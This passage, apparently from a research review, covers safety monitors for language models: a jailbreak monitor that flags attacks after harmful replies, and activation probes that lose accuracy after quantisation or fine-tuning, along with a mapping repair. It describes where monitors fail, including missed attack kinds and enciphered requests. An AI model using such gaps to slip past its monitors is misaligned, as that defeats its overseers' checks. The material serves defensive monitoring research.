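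This is an alternative to broad training data, since the monitor needs no examples of jailbreaks. But it works only for jailbreaks that a user can combine with many different requests, and it acts after the model has given a harmful reply. It also depends on the moderation tool to recognise harm. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag new attacks to analysts, who can then add examples to the main detector's training data.

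### Updates to the monitored model

A probe can also fail because the model it monitors has changed. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open-weight models, updated the models, and ran the same probes on the updated versions. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. Duan counted a probe as stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

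Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, made only 1.9% of probes stale. Common methods of light fine-tuning made 43 to 54% stale. Across all the updates, staleness ranged from 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe lookalikes to 57% for those that detected personal information. A small drop in AUROC could also accompany a larger drop in detection rate. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 AUROC, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

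Other experiments suggest that the damage depends on the model and the update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that safety fine-tuning affected probes more than quantisation did, but the average drop on Qwen2.5-7B was at most 1.2 points. He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to understand text in several ciphers and found that their original probe still worked, with an AUROC as high as 0.989 on enciphered requests. Before the fine-tuning, the probe's AUROC was about 0.60, apparently because the model could not read the ciphers and so had no internal sign of harm to detect.

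Broader training data may not fix staleness, because all of it would have passed through the old model. In Duan's tests, retraining on the updated model's activations usually recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so the fine-tuning had moved the signal without erasing it. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to A·h′, where h′ is an activation from the updated model. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 stale cases by a lenient criterion, which required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. The probes for personal information and harmful prompts returned almost exactly to their original scores. The map restores only the old probe's abilities, so a kind of attack that the probe missed before the update would probably still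 get through.
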